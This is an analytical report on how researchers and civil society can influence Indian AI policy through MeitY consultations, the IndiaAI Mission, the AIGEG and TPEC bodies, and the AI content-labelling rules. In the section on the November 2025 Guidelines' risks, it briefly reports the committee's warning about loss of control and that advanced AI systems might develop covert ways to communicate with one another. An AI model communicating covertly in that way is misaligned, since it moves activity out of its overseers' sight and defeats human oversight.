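# Influencing Indian AI policy through MeitY consultations and IndiaAI Mission calls

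## Who makes India's AI policy and what the consultation rules require

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) makes most of the Indian central government's AI policy. As of early December 2026, India has no Act of Parliament specifically about AI. MeitY instead uses voluntary guidelines, binding rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000, and public funding for research and computing power. Researchers and civil society groups who want to influence that policy can answer a public consultation, try to reach an expert committee, or take on government-funded safety work. How useful these routes are depends a good deal on who sits on the deciding bodies and how far the government's own consultation rules bind it.

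### The ministry and the IndiaAI Mission

AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes MeitY as the "nodal" ministry for information technology, meaning that it formulates national policy and carries it out. The guide has separate chapters on the competition commission, the securities regulator, the Reserve Bank of India and the national computer emergency team, so MeitY is not the only relevant body. A group worried about automated lending may do better to write to the Reserve Bank. Outsiders reach MeitY mainly by sending written responses, or submissions, when it releases a draft for public comment.

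The IndiaAI Mission is the ministry's spending programme. The government approved it in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees), according to MediaNama (2024), a news site on digital policy. IndiaAI, the unit that runs the Mission's calls for proposals, is formally an "Independent Business Division" of the Digital India Corporation, according to Telecom Live's *Ethical AI innovation*. The Corporation belongs to MeitY, so the unit's independence is organisational and it remains within the ministry.

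The Mission chooses whom to fund and work with but does not write binding rules. It is the easiest part of the system to approach. In December 2024 its Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which now houses the IndiaAI Safety Institute, asked for project proposals from "individuals and organisations", according to PTI's *Meity Invites Proposals for Trusted AI Ecosystem*. The Mission's staff also speak on regulation. In October 2026 its chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, called for wider consultation on AI safety rules, though the headline of Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) suggests that Shrivastava was thinking at least partly of India's inclusion in the talks.

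### AIGEG and TPEC

The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) is a newer body that sits above the Mission and cuts across ministries. MeitY created it on 13 April 2026, along with an expert committee to advise it. The ministry had proposed both in its Guidelines of November 2025, where the group was called the AI Governance Group. The ministry's announcement, *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*, calls it the "central institutional mechanism" for developing and coordinating AI policy.

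The founding order, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), names ten members by office. The minister for electronics and IT chairs the group and the junior minister is vice-chair. The other eight are

- the government's principal scientific adviser and its chief economic adviser;
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank;
- the top civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology;
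- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat;
- MeitY's own secretary, who convenes the meetings.

All ten members hold government posts. Under its terms of reference, the group coordinates policy across ministries and regulators, issues guidelines to hold firms to Indian law, studies "regulatory gaps" and the need for legal amendments, and sorts uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". It does not legislate, but a decision to legislate may well start there. Within weeks of the group's creation, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that it would push for a single legal framework covering developers of large language models and chatbots.

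The first complaint about AIGEG was that it left out regulators. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, an April 2026 column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Nadkarni noted public discussion of the group's failure to include the telecom regulator, the competition commission, the Data Protection Board, the Reserve Bank or the securities regulator. The objection has some force, since the order lists coordinating "sectoral regulators" as the group's first task but gives no regulator a seat. The telecommunications secretary is a member, but that is a ministry post.

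Civil society also has no seat on AIGEG or on the committee that advises it. The second order of 13 April, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), lists six members. MeitY's secretary chairs the committee. Two members are academics, B. Ravindran of IIT Madras and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. Representatives of industry bodies hold half the seats, one each for NASSCOM (the software industry's association), the Data Security Council of India and MAIT (the hardware manufacturers' association). MeitY selected the members itself and called the committee a "carefully selected group of experts" in a statement carried in News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). The order contains no procedure for applying or nominating, and no duty to publish the committee's advice.

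TPEC matters more to people working on AI safety than its advisory status suggests, because its tasks include briefing AIGEG on new AI capabilities and identifying risks and gaps in regulation. Technical evidence would be useful for both tasks. The committee can hear outsiders, but the order doesn't require it to. The only provision for outside input in either order is AIGEG's instruction to work "with industry and other stakeholders" on a ten-year roadmap for AI deployment, which is largely about jobs and automation. An outsider's best chance is probably to go through someone who already has a seat, which will be easier for an academic than for an advocacy group.

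### Guidelines, rules and Acts

What comes out of this machinery differs a great deal in legal force, and the consultation duties differ with it.

Guidelines and advisories are not legally binding, so a company that ignores the India AI Governance Guidelines breaks no law by doing so. But Mondaq's *India's multilayered, decentralised and principle-driven AI governance framework* puts them among the "soft-law" instruments that strongly influence regulators and companies. A regulator can also make them more specific for its own sector.

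Rules are binding. When an Act of Parliament leaves details to the government, the ministry in charge can fill them in by notification, without a new vote. This is called subordinate legislation. One example is the IT Rules of 2021, which set duties for online platforms and which MeitY has amended to require labels on AI-generated content. A ministry can make rules quickly, but only within the limits of the parent Act.

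A new Act has the widest reach and takes longest. Under the government's manual of parliamentary procedure (chapter 9, *Legislation*, 2025), the ministry responsible for the subject starts the proposal and works out its substance "in consultation with all the interests and authorities concerned". The Law Ministry then examines it, the Cabinet approves it and Parliament votes. Amending an existing Act also needs Parliament's approval, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that amending the Information Technology Act would take less time than passing a new Act. In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI's risks now warrant a law and promised a consultation paper, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

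### The Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy

The government's general standard for such consultations is a document of twelve short paragraphs from early 2014, which the Law Ministry sent to every department with a letter dated 5 February. The Department of Telecommunications' *Policy on pre-legislative consultation* (2014) includes a copy, which contains the requirements.

A ministry should publish the draft legislation, or at least a brief justification for it, its essential elements, its broad financial implications, and an estimate of its effects on the environment, fundamental rights and livelihoods. The ministry should keep this material public for at least thirty days. Every draft should come with a note explaining its key provisions in simple language. Under paragraph 6, the ministry should then post a summary of the comments on its website. It may also meet stakeholders, but it decides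 whom to meet and how.

Law and Other Things' *New Policy on Pre-Legislative Scrutiny of Bills* called the words "at least" an escape route, because they let a department publish only an outline of a bill and withhold its text. Paragraph 6 calls only for a summary of the feedback, so a ministry can comply without releasing any submissions or telling the public why it accepted or rejected a suggestion. The ministry gives its response to the Cabinet. Under paragraph 9, as transcribed on the study site Frontdesk, its Cabinet note must include a summary of the feedback "along with its response". If a bill later goes to a parliamentary standing committee, paragraph 10 requires the ministry to give the committee a summary of the process too.

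The policy's text does not cover non-binding guidelines. The covering letter applies the policy to "any legislative proposal" on its way to the Cabinet and adds that it should "guide and govern" subordinate legislation. The policy's own paragraphs mention bills, draft legislation and rules, but not guidelines, advisories, committee reports or calls for research proposals. MeitY can therefore choose whether to invite comments on guidelines, what deadline to set and how much of the response to publish. The thirty-day and summary requirements do apply to an amendment to the IT Rules or a bill on AI.

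Paragraph 11 of the policy lets a ministry skip consultation if it finds it not "feasible or desirable", provided that it records its reasons in the note for the Cabinet. PRS Legislative Research's *When the state listens* interprets this as an exception for exceptional circumstances, but "desirable" is broader than that. The safeguard also fits bills better than rules, because it assumes that there is a Cabinet note, and the policy gives no other place for a ministry to record why it did not consult on a set of rules.

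### Whether anyone can enforce the policy

The government has made conflicting statements about whether the policy is binding. In March 2021 several members of Parliament asked whether it was "not mandatory". Ravi Shankar Prasad, then minister for both law and IT, did not say yes or no. He replied that the Law Ministry had circulated the policy "for strict adherence and compliance", according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Legislative Impact Assessment* (2021). Eleven months later Prasad's successor as law minister, Kiren Rijiju, told the upper house that paragraph 11 gives ministries "sufficient leeway" to avoid the policy. Rijiju added, according to PTI's *Ministries have sufficient leeway to forego pre-legislative public consultation*, that the Law Ministry keeps no record of who complies. Yet paragraph 8 gives the Law Ministry the job of checking compliance each time it examines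 a draft.

Compliance has been poor where it has been measured. The Hindu reported in 2021 that ministries had brought 227 of 301 bills to Parliament since 2014 without any prior consultation, and that at least 40 of the other 74 had fallen short of the thirty-day minimum. At most 34 bills, about one in nine, therefore met it. The count does not include rules.

Courts have offered limited help. The policy is an instruction the executive gave itself, and none of its twelve paragraphs gives the public a right or a remedy. When a doctor asked the Delhi High Court in 2020 to extend the consultation on a health data policy, the judges declined, warning against making procedure so "cumbersome or complicated" that the government would stop issuing policies. But they told the government to decide the doctor's written complaint, as Deccan Herald's *High Court declines to entertain PIL for extending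 consultative process* reported.

The best precedent for a challenger is the Supreme Court's judgment of 11 May 2016 in *Cellular Operators Association of India v. TRAI*. The telecom regulator, TRAI, had ordered phone companies to compensate customers for dropped calls. According to Law and Other Things' *Supreme Court on Pre-Legislative Consultation* (2016), the case has important implications for subordinate legislation generally. Sundaresan writes in *No harm in pre-consultation* that the court found TRAI's handling of its consultation, including the comments it received, arbitrary and unconstitutional, and remarked that India should have a law requiring consultation. But TRAI's governing statute obliges it to be transparent, so the ruling does not apply directly to a ministry subject only to the 2014 policy. Two members of Parliament introduced private bills in 2019 to give consultation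 a statutory basis, but neither became law.

TRAI now runs its own AI consultations. On 30 October 2026 it published draft guidelines applying the India AI Governance Guidelines to telecoms, with comments due by 27 November, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). The draft would have operators adopt board-approved AI policies, classify systems by risk and report serious incidents, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. A separate government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months, but still had not prepared it in early October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

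### Asking to see the submissions

Ministries seldom publish the comments they receive. Civis, an Indian group that promotes public consultation, scored 286 consultations by central ministries, states and regulators on a five-point scale. *A Score Card for Pre-Legislative Consultation* (Dandekar and Vasudev, 2025) gives an average of 1.59 for publishing a report, a summary or the responses themselves. The average for answering letters and records requests was 3.84, but Civis scored this only for the 26 consultations on its awards shortlist, which were presumably among the better run. Kerala published nothing about the comments on its draft IT policy and scored one out of five, yet officials supplied a list of all the comments when Civis filed a request under the Right to Information Act of 2005 (an RTI request).

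MeitY has been less forthcoming. In November 2020 Anushka Jain asked it for copies of all responses to a public consultation on non-personal data, meaning data that does not identify individuals. An expert committee that MeitY set up in 2019 had run the consultation on its draft report. The ministry replied that it was not the custodian of the committee's information, and upheld that answer on internal appeal. The case then went to the Central Information Commission, which hears final appeals under the Act.

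Jain's lawyers pointed out that MeitY had created and paid for the committee and that its logo was on both of the committee's reports. They cited paragraph 6 of the consultation policy to argue that public comments belong on the public record. They added that in August 2021 the agriculture ministry had handed over every submission on its own digital consultation paper. At the hearing, MeitY's officer could not say who held the records if the ministry did not.

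In *Anushka Jain vs Ministry Of Electronics & Information Technology* (2022), the information commissioner, Vanaja Sarna, rejected the ministry's position because MeitY controlled the committee, which put the committee's documents within the ministry's reach under the Act. She directed the ministry to get help from whoever held the records and send Jain "a suitable final reply" within ten days. She did not direct MeitY to release the comments, and she did not rule on the argument from paragraph 6, which was weak because the committee report was not draft legislation. The order came almost twenty months after Jain's request. It means MeitY cannot easily disown the papers of a committee it has set up, which ought to hold for TPEC as well.

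Other grounds for refusal remain. In 2024 MeitY turned down MediaNama's request for the ideas, proposals and comments it had received on responsible AI, citing section 8(1)(e) of the Act. That section protects information someone holds in a "fiduciary relationship", a position of trust, unless a larger public interest justifies disclosure. The request concerned responses to IndiaAI's January 2024 *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI*, which offered grants to ten research projects, so the refusal was not a ruling on policy submissions. Grant applicants submit unpublished ideas in competition with one another, so confidentiality is easier to defend for them than for people commenting on a public draft. When MediaNama also asked which organisations had received the grants, the reply was "No such information available".

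The government has nonetheless used the same exemption in lawmaking. afaqs!'s *I&B Min refuses to share info on Broadcast Bill* reports that the information and broadcasting ministry cited it, along with section 8(1)(d), when the activist Anjali Bhardwaj asked which stakeholders had received a draft broadcasting bill in July 2024. A simpler option for groups that want their arguments on the public record is to publish their own submissions the day they send them.

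## The AI governance guidelines, from the January 2025 draft to the final text

MeitY did not have to consult anyone on its AI governance guidelines, but it took comments on a draft for just over seven weeks in early 2025. Several groups published their comments, so anyone can compare their requests with the draft and the final text.

### The subcommittee and its January 2025 report

In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI regulation under Ajay Kumar Sood, its principal scientific adviser. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, later told Parliament that the group's members came from academia, industry and government, but did not mention civil society, according to Storyboard18 (2025), a media and marketing news site. A subcommittee formed on 9 November 2023 under Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras drafted the report. Hindustan Times (2025) had reported on the draft's contents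 in October 2024, so the text was well advanced when MeitY released it on 6 January 2025.

At least one rights group had some contact with the ministry before then. Access Now (2025), an international digital rights organisation, took part in a MeitY roundtable on 7 October 2024. The event was called "Ensuring AI Safety", so it may have had little to do with the draft.

The subcommittee made six recommendations, which Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* sets out:

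- a permanent inter-ministerial committee to coordinate AI policy, with outside members such as industry experts and academics sitting beside officials and regulators;
- a Technical Secretariat inside MeitY to advise that committee;
- a database of AI incidents, which the Secretariat would run;
- voluntary industry commitments on transparency, plus baseline commitments for highly capable or widely deployed systems;
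- a study of technological measures against AI risks;
- a sub-group to suggest provisions for the Digital India Act, a proposed replacement for the Information Technology Act of 2000.

It also listed eight principles, including transparency, accountability, fairness and "digital by design governance", according to Independent Directors Databank (2025), a registry for company directors. It treated harm mitigation as "the core regulatory principle", but said the risk of harm had to be "real and specific" to justify regulation, because regulation places some burden on everyone. It left open whether the government should regulate AI technology itself or only its applications.

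Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, thought the focus on harm brought India closer to the European Union's AI Act than to Britain's more permissive approach. The subcommittee had considered licensing AI firms and regulating particular activities, and preferred to start with activities. Sridhar could not tell whether it wanted a statute, and warned that relying on voluntary commitments might weaken the whole scheme. Sridhar also complained that the subcommittee's report hardly dealt with the use of personal data to train AI models.

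### How MeitY took comments

MeitY first set a deadline of 27 January for comments, three weeks after publication. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), an Indian digital rights group, called this far too short. The foundation says MeitY extended the deadline after it and other civil society organisations urged the ministry to do so. Adgully's *MeitY extends deadline for AI governance guidelines feedback* (2025) likewise attributes the new date, 27 February, to stakeholders' requests for more time. No change in the text of the guidelines has such a clear link to an outside request. The extension took the comment period past the thirty days that the government's policy requires for draft legislation.

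MeitY took comments only through an online form and issued its documents only in English. The foundation also objected to this, saying it shut out marginalised communities, smaller businesses and people who do not speak English. It asked MeitY to consult in several languages, hold public hearings, publish every submission and let respondents comment on one another's arguments. The foundation's legal argument, which relied on the 2014 policy, was weak, but its practical complaint is valid.

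The form also shaped what people wrote. The Centre for Internet & Society (2025), an Indian research organisation, followed MeitY's instructions and arranged its comments under the report's own headings. This format suits corrections to particular passages better than objections to the whole approach. Seven law students in Bhopal used it to submit a long table of issues and suggested changes, the Cell for Law and Technology's *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). One entry asks the subcommittee to stop calling the last stage of an AI system's life "diffusion", because readers might confuse it with diffusion models, a technique for generating images and other data. An open form has the advantage over a roundtable that the students could contribute without an invitation.

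Officials have presented the consultation as broad. IndiaAI says the consultation was meant to ensure that governance "reflected India's aspirations". At the launch of the final text, Abhishek Singh, then head of the IndiaAI Mission, called the comments "a clear sign of strong engagement across sectors", according to MeitY (2025). In December 2025 Prasada told the upper house that India's AI strategy followed "extensive consultation with stakeholders", as ANI's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* reported. These descriptions may be true of the people who responded, but they don't account for those who couldn't, and nobody can use them to check what the respondents said.

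### More than 100 suggestions or more than 2,500 submissions

The government has given two very different figures for the response to the consultation. On 19 March 2025, three weeks after the consultation closed, Prasada told the lower house that MeitY had received more than 100 suggestions, Storyboard18 reported. The final text, MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, reports more than 2,500 submissions. Its first annexure lists the sources as government bodies, academic institutions, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals.

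No public explanation reconciles the two figures. Prasada's written answer to the upper house on 21 March, MeitY's *Safeguarding Privacy and Addressing Bias in AI Applications* (2025), reports that the consultation was complete but gives no number. Late submissions seem unlikely to account for a twenty-five-fold difference. Officials may have counted respondents in March and individual comments in November. A hundred organisations commenting on twenty-five passages each would produce 2,500 entries, and the Bhopal students' table suggests that twenty-five is plausible. But this is a guess, and the annexure's use of the word "submissions" counts against it. Until MeitY explains the difference, neither figure is a reliable measure of how many people took part.

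### The drafting committee of July 2025

Almost five months after comments closed, MeitY appointed a new committee to review them and write the final text. Annexure 1 of the Guidelines lists eleven people, with Ravindran again as chair.

| Name | Affiliation in Annexure 1 |
|---|---|
| Balaraman Ravindran (chair) | Professor, IIT Madras |
| Abhishek Singh | Additional secretary, MeitY |
| Debjani Ghosh | Distinguished fellow, NITI Aayog |
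| Kalika Bali | Adviser on safe and trusted AI, IndiaAI |
| Rahul Matthan | Partner, Trilegal (a law firm) |
| Amlan Mohanty | Non-resident fellow, NITI Aayog |
| Sharad Sharma | Co-founder, iSPIRT (a software industry think tank) |
| Kavita Bhatia | Scientist, MeitY, and chief operating officer, IndiaAI |
| Abhishek Aggarwal | Scientist, MeitY |
| Avinash Agarwal | Deputy director general, Department of Telecommunications |
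| Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan | Deputy general manager, IndiaAI |

Five of the eleven people listed were officials or IndiaAI managers. Another three, Ghosh, Bali and Mohanty, are listed with fellowships or advisory posts at government bodies. The other three are an academic, a lawyer and the co-founder of an industry think tank. Nobody on the list represents a digital rights group, a consumer organisation or a trade union.

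The annexure gives the same five terms of reference for this committee and the earlier subcommittee. They were to

- recommend a framework that promotes innovation and adoption while mitigating risks to individuals and society;
- give a rationale for India's approach based on local factors;
- create a foundation of trust for the long-term development of AI;
- provide practical guidelines for industry that make business easier and Indian firms more competitive;
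- provide principles for sectoral agencies and regulators.

Any request for binding duties on companies was therefore a poor fit for the committee's brief. The brief also did not require the committee to answer comments or explain which ones it had accepted.

Appointment looks like a much stronger route to influence than a submission, because members wrote the text while respondents could only request changes. It is also hard for outsiders to get appointed. The annexure gives no selection criteria or nomination procedure, and past service seems to count for a lot. Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma had all served on the 2023 subcommittee, so three people connected with the draft helped to judge the criticism of it. Ravindran then gained a seat on TPEC in 2026. For a researcher, a fellowship at NITI Aayog or advisory work for IndiaAI is probably a more realistic start than direct appointment. Membership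 is evidence only of access, since the Guidelines don't attribute any passage to a particular member.

Bali's entry in the annexure gives only the IndiaAI role, while MeitY's launch announcement lists Bali as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research India. A person can hold both positions, and there is no suggestion that Bali concealed either. But someone who read only the Guidelines would not learn that a researcher at a large AI company had helped to write them. The Centre for Internet & Society had asked for full disclosure of experts' affiliations, though its request was about the proposed Technical Secretariat.

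### What the committee changed

MeitY released the Guidelines on 5 November 2025. The committee replaced the January draft's eight principles with seven "sutras": trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The third sutra puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. Reducing harm is no longer the sole core of regulation, but it remains one of the committee's two stated goals, and Sood still called "Do No Harm" the guiding principle at the launch.

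The committee took these principles, with some adaptation, from a Reserve Bank of India committee's report on AI in finance, not from the consultation. That report appeared in August 2025, about six months after MeitY stopped taking comments, so no respondent could comment on using its principles for the whole economy.

The final text also changed the proposed institutions. The inter-ministerial committee became the AI Governance Group, whose suggested members were government agencies, regulators and official advisory bodies. The subcommittee had wanted outside members to sit alongside the officials, but the final text moved them down to an advisory committee, TPEC. It also dropped the Technical Secretariat and gave much of its technical work to the AI Safety Institute. When MeitY set up the group in 2026 as AIGEG, it left out the regulators too.

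The committee judged that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It favoured enforcing existing laws and amending them where they fell short. For instance, it wanted the Information Technology Act amended to clarify how it applies to developers, deployers and users of AI. Section 79 of that Act protects platforms from liability for what other people post, and the committee doubted that the protection would extend to many systems that generate or modify content themselves. It proposed "graded" liability, which would depend on what a company does, how much risk it could foresee and how careful it was.

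People working on AI safety will find the risk section most useful. It covers malicious use, bias, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. On loss of control, the committee recommended human review at critical decision points, along with monitoring, testing and audit trails in critical sectors. Where systems act too fast for a person to intervene, as in high-speed trading, it suggested circuit breakers and automatic limits. It also warned that advanced systems might develop covert ways to communicate with one another.

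Most measures for companies are voluntary. The committee proposed incentives such as public certification and access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal immunity), and expected some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matured. According to ANI, Prasada told the upper house in December 2025 that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment" of high-risk AI, which overstates the force of a voluntary document.

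### What respondents asked for and what the final text contains

The Internet Freedom Foundation wanted the framework to treat high-risk AI, such as systems used in policing or welfare, differently from simple chatbots. It also wanted legislation to require external audits. The January report's baseline commitments for powerful systems were voluntary. In the Guidelines, the committee called for an India-specific risk classification system and accepted that high-risk uses in health or finance may need additional safeguards. This is close to the distinction the foundation wanted, but the Guidelines do not make audits compulsory. They include third-party audits as a way to support voluntary compliance.

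Even the match on categories is poor evidence that the foundation caused the change. The Bhopal students had pointed to the EU's treatment of high-risk systems. RegHorizon's *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) warned that a one-size-fits-all approach could regulate some applications too much and others too little. Any of these submissions could have persuaded the committee, as could the EU's law itself, which the committee summarised in an annexure. The refusal to mandate audits is easier to explain, because MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, had said in January 2025, while the consultation was open, that existing legal frameworks were sufficient for the time being, as the Centre for Internet & Society noted in its submission.

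The centre's own requests included opening the incident database to research institutions and civil society, as the OECD does with its AI Incidents Monitor. It worried that the Secretariat would rely on reports from public bodies, which often deploy systems they did not build and may not understand. The committee widened the range of people who could report, so that companies, regulators and individuals could all do so without the threat of penalties. But it did not promise outside researchers access to the data, which matters more to a group that wants to study AI failures.

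The closest match is the Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025). The project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that obligations should depend entirely on the application and the sector. A diagnostic tool, for example, might face the same kind of review as a prescription drug. The subcommittee had left open whether to regulate technology or applications. The committee decided, in line with the project's argument, that India would in general govern applications through the relevant sectoral regulators and leave the underlying technology alone. But the subcommittee had already leaned towards regulating activities, so the committee may simply have been completing the subcommittee's reasoning. The project also advised MeitY to draw on existing global incident databases instead of building another. The committee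 adopted the OECD's definition of an incident but kept the plan for a national database.

The law students may have had a smaller success. They complained that the January report blurred transparency (openness about a system) with explainability (understandable reasons for its decisions), and the Guidelines define the two terms separately in a glossary. But the distinction is standard in the field, and the committee included IT specialists, so it would probably have defined both terms without the students' comment.

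Influence is harder to judge on copyright. The Centre for Internet & Society had urged the government to develop suitable exceptions for training AI models, and had disputed the subcommittee's narrow interpretation of the existing ones. The committee kept to a narrow interpretation of current law, but suggested that the separate government committee on copyright consider allowing text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. This is a real move towards the centre's position, but the committee gave innovation and the example of the EU, Japan, Singapore and Britain as its reasons. It also described technology companies, publishers, creators and civil society as sharply divided on the subject.

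A record of how the committee handled each comment would be better evidence of influence, but MeitY has not published one. The Guidelines' six annexures cover the committee's background, foreign and Indian law, voluntary frameworks and technical standards, but include no summary of the comments or table of responses. The committee's working papers might contain this information, and the ruling in Anushka Jain's case should help anyone who asks for them. An RTI request could cover the list of respondents, the method behind each of the two counts, and any notes on which suggestions the committee accepted.

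## The AI labelling rules and the planned AI law

When MeitY released its voluntary Guidelines in November 2025, it was also taking comments on binding rules about AI-generated content. Those rules came into force in February 2026. MeitY made some of the changes that outside groups had requested but also added duties that were not in the draft. Its other attempt at binding regulation, an AI law, has not yet reached the consultation paper stage.

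### The October 2025 draft

MeitY published the draft amendment to the IT Rules on 22 October 2025. The *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* defined "synthetically generated information" as anything created or altered by computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". Read literally, the definition covered text and even a retouched photo.

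The draft would have required any service that lets people make such material to mark it with a label or identifier covering at least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of an audio clip. Large social media platforms (those with more than five million registered users in India) would also have had to ask uploaders whether their content was synthetic, check the answers with technical tools and label synthetic content. A platform that knowingly allowed unlabelled synthetic content would have risked losing its protection under section 79 of the Information Technology Act. The draft did not change the deadlines for removing unlawful content.

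Respondents had to email their comments in a Word or PDF file by 6 November and link each one to a particular rule, according to Lexplosion's *MeitY invites comments on draft IT Rules to curb misuse* (2025). MeitY later extended the deadline to 13 November (Storyboard18, 2025). This gave respondents 22 days in total, eight fewer than the 30 set out in the 2014 consultation policy. MeitY had allowed more than twice as long for comments on its non-binding guidelines.

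Some respondents published their comments. The Indian digital rights group SFLC.in called the ministry's aim commendable in its *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021*. WITNESS (2025), an international organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, sent a rule-by-rule response on 6 November. It thought the draft was too broad and too focused on platforms, and warned that the rules could lead to the removal of satire, art and journalism.

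### What MeitY changed

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026 as G.S.R. 120(E), and they took effect on 20 February, according to Simpliance's *Notification on the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* (2026). Platforms had ten days to prepare. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) is the fullest public comparison of the two texts. SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026) sets out the final duties of large platforms, and Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) gives the old and new removal deadlines.

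| Subject | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Anything synthetic that looks authentic | Audio and visual content only, with routine edits exempt |
| Label | At least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of the audio | Prominent label, with no fixed size |
| Metadata | Permanent identifier as an alternative to a label | Permanent metadata as well as a label, where technically feasible |
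| Large platforms | Ask uploaders, check their answers, label | The same |
| Blocking unlawful synthetic content in advance | No such duty | Automated measures compulsory |
| Removing unlawful content after an official or court order | No change to the existing 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaints about nudity or impersonation | No change to the existing 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Giving a user's identity to a complainant | No provision | Allowed, subject to other law |

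WITNESS counts three improvements: MeitY dropped the 10% label, limited the rules to audio and visual content, and exempted routine work such as colour correction and transcription. It says these changes partly adopt its recommendations and thanks the government for its "responsiveness to civil society input". The consultation very probably did improve the rules. Crediting any one respondent is harder, because the companies that would have had to cover a tenth of every picture also had reasons to object.

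MeitY was willing to make the rules narrower and cheaper to follow, but not to give users new rights or extend the rules to new companies. It refused WITNESS's requests that platforms notify users before removing most kinds of content, let them contest the decision, and publish removal and error rates. It also refused to make the developers of AI models share responsibility with the platforms that host the results, as WITNESS wanted. There is a legal reason for leaving out developers, because the IT Rules get their force from an Act that regulates intermediaries (services that carry or host other people's content). According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament in July 2026 that whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary depends on what the service does.

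MeitY also kept the duty to verify uploaders' declarations, despite doubts about whether detection technology works. WITNESS says its own benchmark found that detection tools give inconsistent results across file types and settings, with many false positives and false negatives. A platform that relies on them could label genuine footage of police violence as synthetic and miss a well-made deepfake. The draft required "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures, but the final text requires only "appropriate" ones.

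### Duties that MeitY never put out for comment

The shorter removal deadlines are the most important addition. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) points out that they apply to all unlawful content, not only AI content. A small discussion forum with no interest in AI had little reason to read a draft on deepfake labels, and the draft contained nothing about deadlines.

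The final rules made three more changes that were not in the October draft. They require services that enable synthetic content to use automated tools to block any that violates "any law for the time being in force". WITNESS objects that this makes platforms screen for every kind of illegality, with no notice to the people they block. The rules also let a platform reveal a user's identity to someone who claims to be a victim, without a court order or a warning to the user. Finally, they changed an older duty to "endeavour to deploy" technical measures into a duty to deploy them, according to Sagus Legal's *MeitY notifies IT Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Amendment Rules* (2026).

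Consultation would have little point if a ministry could not change a draft afterwards. The government also had a reason to act quickly, because people were increasingly using AI to produce obscene and deceptive material. Even WITNESS accepts very short deadlines for child sexual abuse material and intimate images, but it objects that the same three-hour deadline applies to defamation, where a platform's safest course is to delete content before assessing it. A second round of comments would have brought out this kind of objection. Respondents can partly protect themselves by commenting on neighbouring provisions as well as the proposed ones, and by asking the ministry to consult again before it adds a new duty.

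### The 2026 amendments and the power to issue binding advisories

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed more changes to the IT Rules. The most contentious was a new Rule 3(4), which would require platforms to follow the ministry's written advisories, codes of practice and guidelines or risk losing their section 79 protection. Platforms had been able to contest such advisories or delay acting on them without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). The draft would also subject ordinary users who post news to the oversight that applies to registered news publishers.

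A 2024 advisory shows why the proposal matters for AI. MeitY issued it on 1 March 2024, without consultation, telling companies to get government permission before offering "unreliable" or under-tested AI models to Indian users. On 15 March MeitY replaced it with one that dropped the permission requirement and instead asked companies to label possibly unreliable output. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) links this reversal to an industry backlash.

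Under Rule 3(4), a platform that ignored such an advisory would have risked losing its legal protection. The draft requires each instruction to name its legal basis and be consistent with the Act, and the 2024 permission requirement might well have failed that test. But advisories fall outside the 2014 consultation policy, so the rule would let MeitY create binding duties without consulting anyone first.

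Industry and civil society both objected to the draft. The Internet Freedom Foundation objected on the day it appeared, calling it a sweeping power, according to ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms’ compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026). Chambers' *India tightens oversight on AI generated content under IT Rules* (2026) describes the objections of two industry bodies that represent big social media companies. IAMAI wanted the ministry to withdraw Rule 3(4), while the Broadband India Forum suggested that only formally notified rules should bind platforms.

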